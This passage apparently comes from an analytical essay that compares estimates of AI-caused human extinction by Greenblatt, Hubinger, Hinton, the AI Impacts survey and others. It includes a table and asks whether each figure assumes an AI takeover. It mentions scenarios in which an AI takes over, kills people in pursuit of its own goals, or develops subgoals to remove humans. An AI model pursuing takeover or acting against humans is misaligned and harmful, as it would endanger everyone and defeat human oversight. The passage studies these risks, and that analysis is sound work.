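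The product also leaves out other causes of extinction. Greenblatt's estimates for AI killing everyone because it wants to, or in the course of taking over, add up to about 8 per cent of takeovers. For the optimistic reader, that is a 0.4 per cent chance overall, more than the 0.3 per cent from industry. For the pessimist, these causes add only about one percentage point, because industry would already have killed everyone in most takeovers. Both readers would also have to add the chance that people cause extinction without an AI takeover, by releasing an engineered disease or racing to build more factories.

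### What the well-known estimates cover

The best-known recent figure is Hubinger's. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes his post, which puts the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considers the risk from existing models low, so his figure is mostly a judgement about systems that nobody has built. He did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

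Such figures change easily as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, describes Hubinger's estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, although it covers the decade to 2036. At a steady yearly risk, 10 per cent over ten years would be only about 4 per cent by the end of 2030, and less if the danger comes mainly from later systems. But she is right in her main criticism, that no data supports these percentages and that a number makes a personal opinion sound scientific.

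Hinton gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity over the next few decades. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called this "not grounded on science", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The bus analogy is a good argument for caution if the chance really is 10 per cent, but it is not evidence for that figure.

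According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), Hinton himself admitted in his BBC interview in September that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but said it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1 per cent. He had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thought it might come within ten. Huang is right that no established method produces Hinton's number, but none produces a very low one either.

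Surveys include more people, but they don't solve this problem. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group, asked only about those outcomes happening because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording evidently affected the answers a good deal.

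*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could favour this because they worry about cyberattacks or unemployment, so the result doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

| Estimate | Figure | Outcome | Period | Does it assume a takeover? |
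|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 25%, including 15% from industry | Extinction | 300 years after the takeover | Yes |
| Levin | 29% | Extinction, or a tiny fraction left in zoo-like conditions | Not stated | No |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | To September 2036 | No |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades | No |
| AI Impacts survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | No |

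Only Greenblatt gives a separate figure for deaths from industrial expansion, and it is conditional on an AI takeover. The others give one figure that also covers the other ways AI might kill people. Hinton seems to be thinking of causes other than industry. In September he mentioned cyberattacks and lethal viruses, and *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that AI might develop subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people". That is closer to killing people because they are in the way than to letting them die as a side effect of building factories.

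Some warnings concern only the takeover. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. His warning bears only on the first row of the two readers' table. The survey's median of 5 per cent doesn't isolate extinction either, because it includes disempowerment. If the full 5 per cent were the chance of a takeover, Greenblatt's figures would imply about a 1.2 per cent chance of extinction, including about 0.8 per cent from industry.

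Hubinger's figure is especially hard to apply to industry because of its deadline. If the world's energy use doubled every year from 2035, the heat would not become deadly to most people until the late 2040s. For industrial heat to kill everyone by September 2036, machines able to do every job would have to arrive within a few years, and industry would then have to double every few weeks or months. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction by then above 10 per cent must either expect such growth or be thinking mostly of faster methods, such as an engineered disease.
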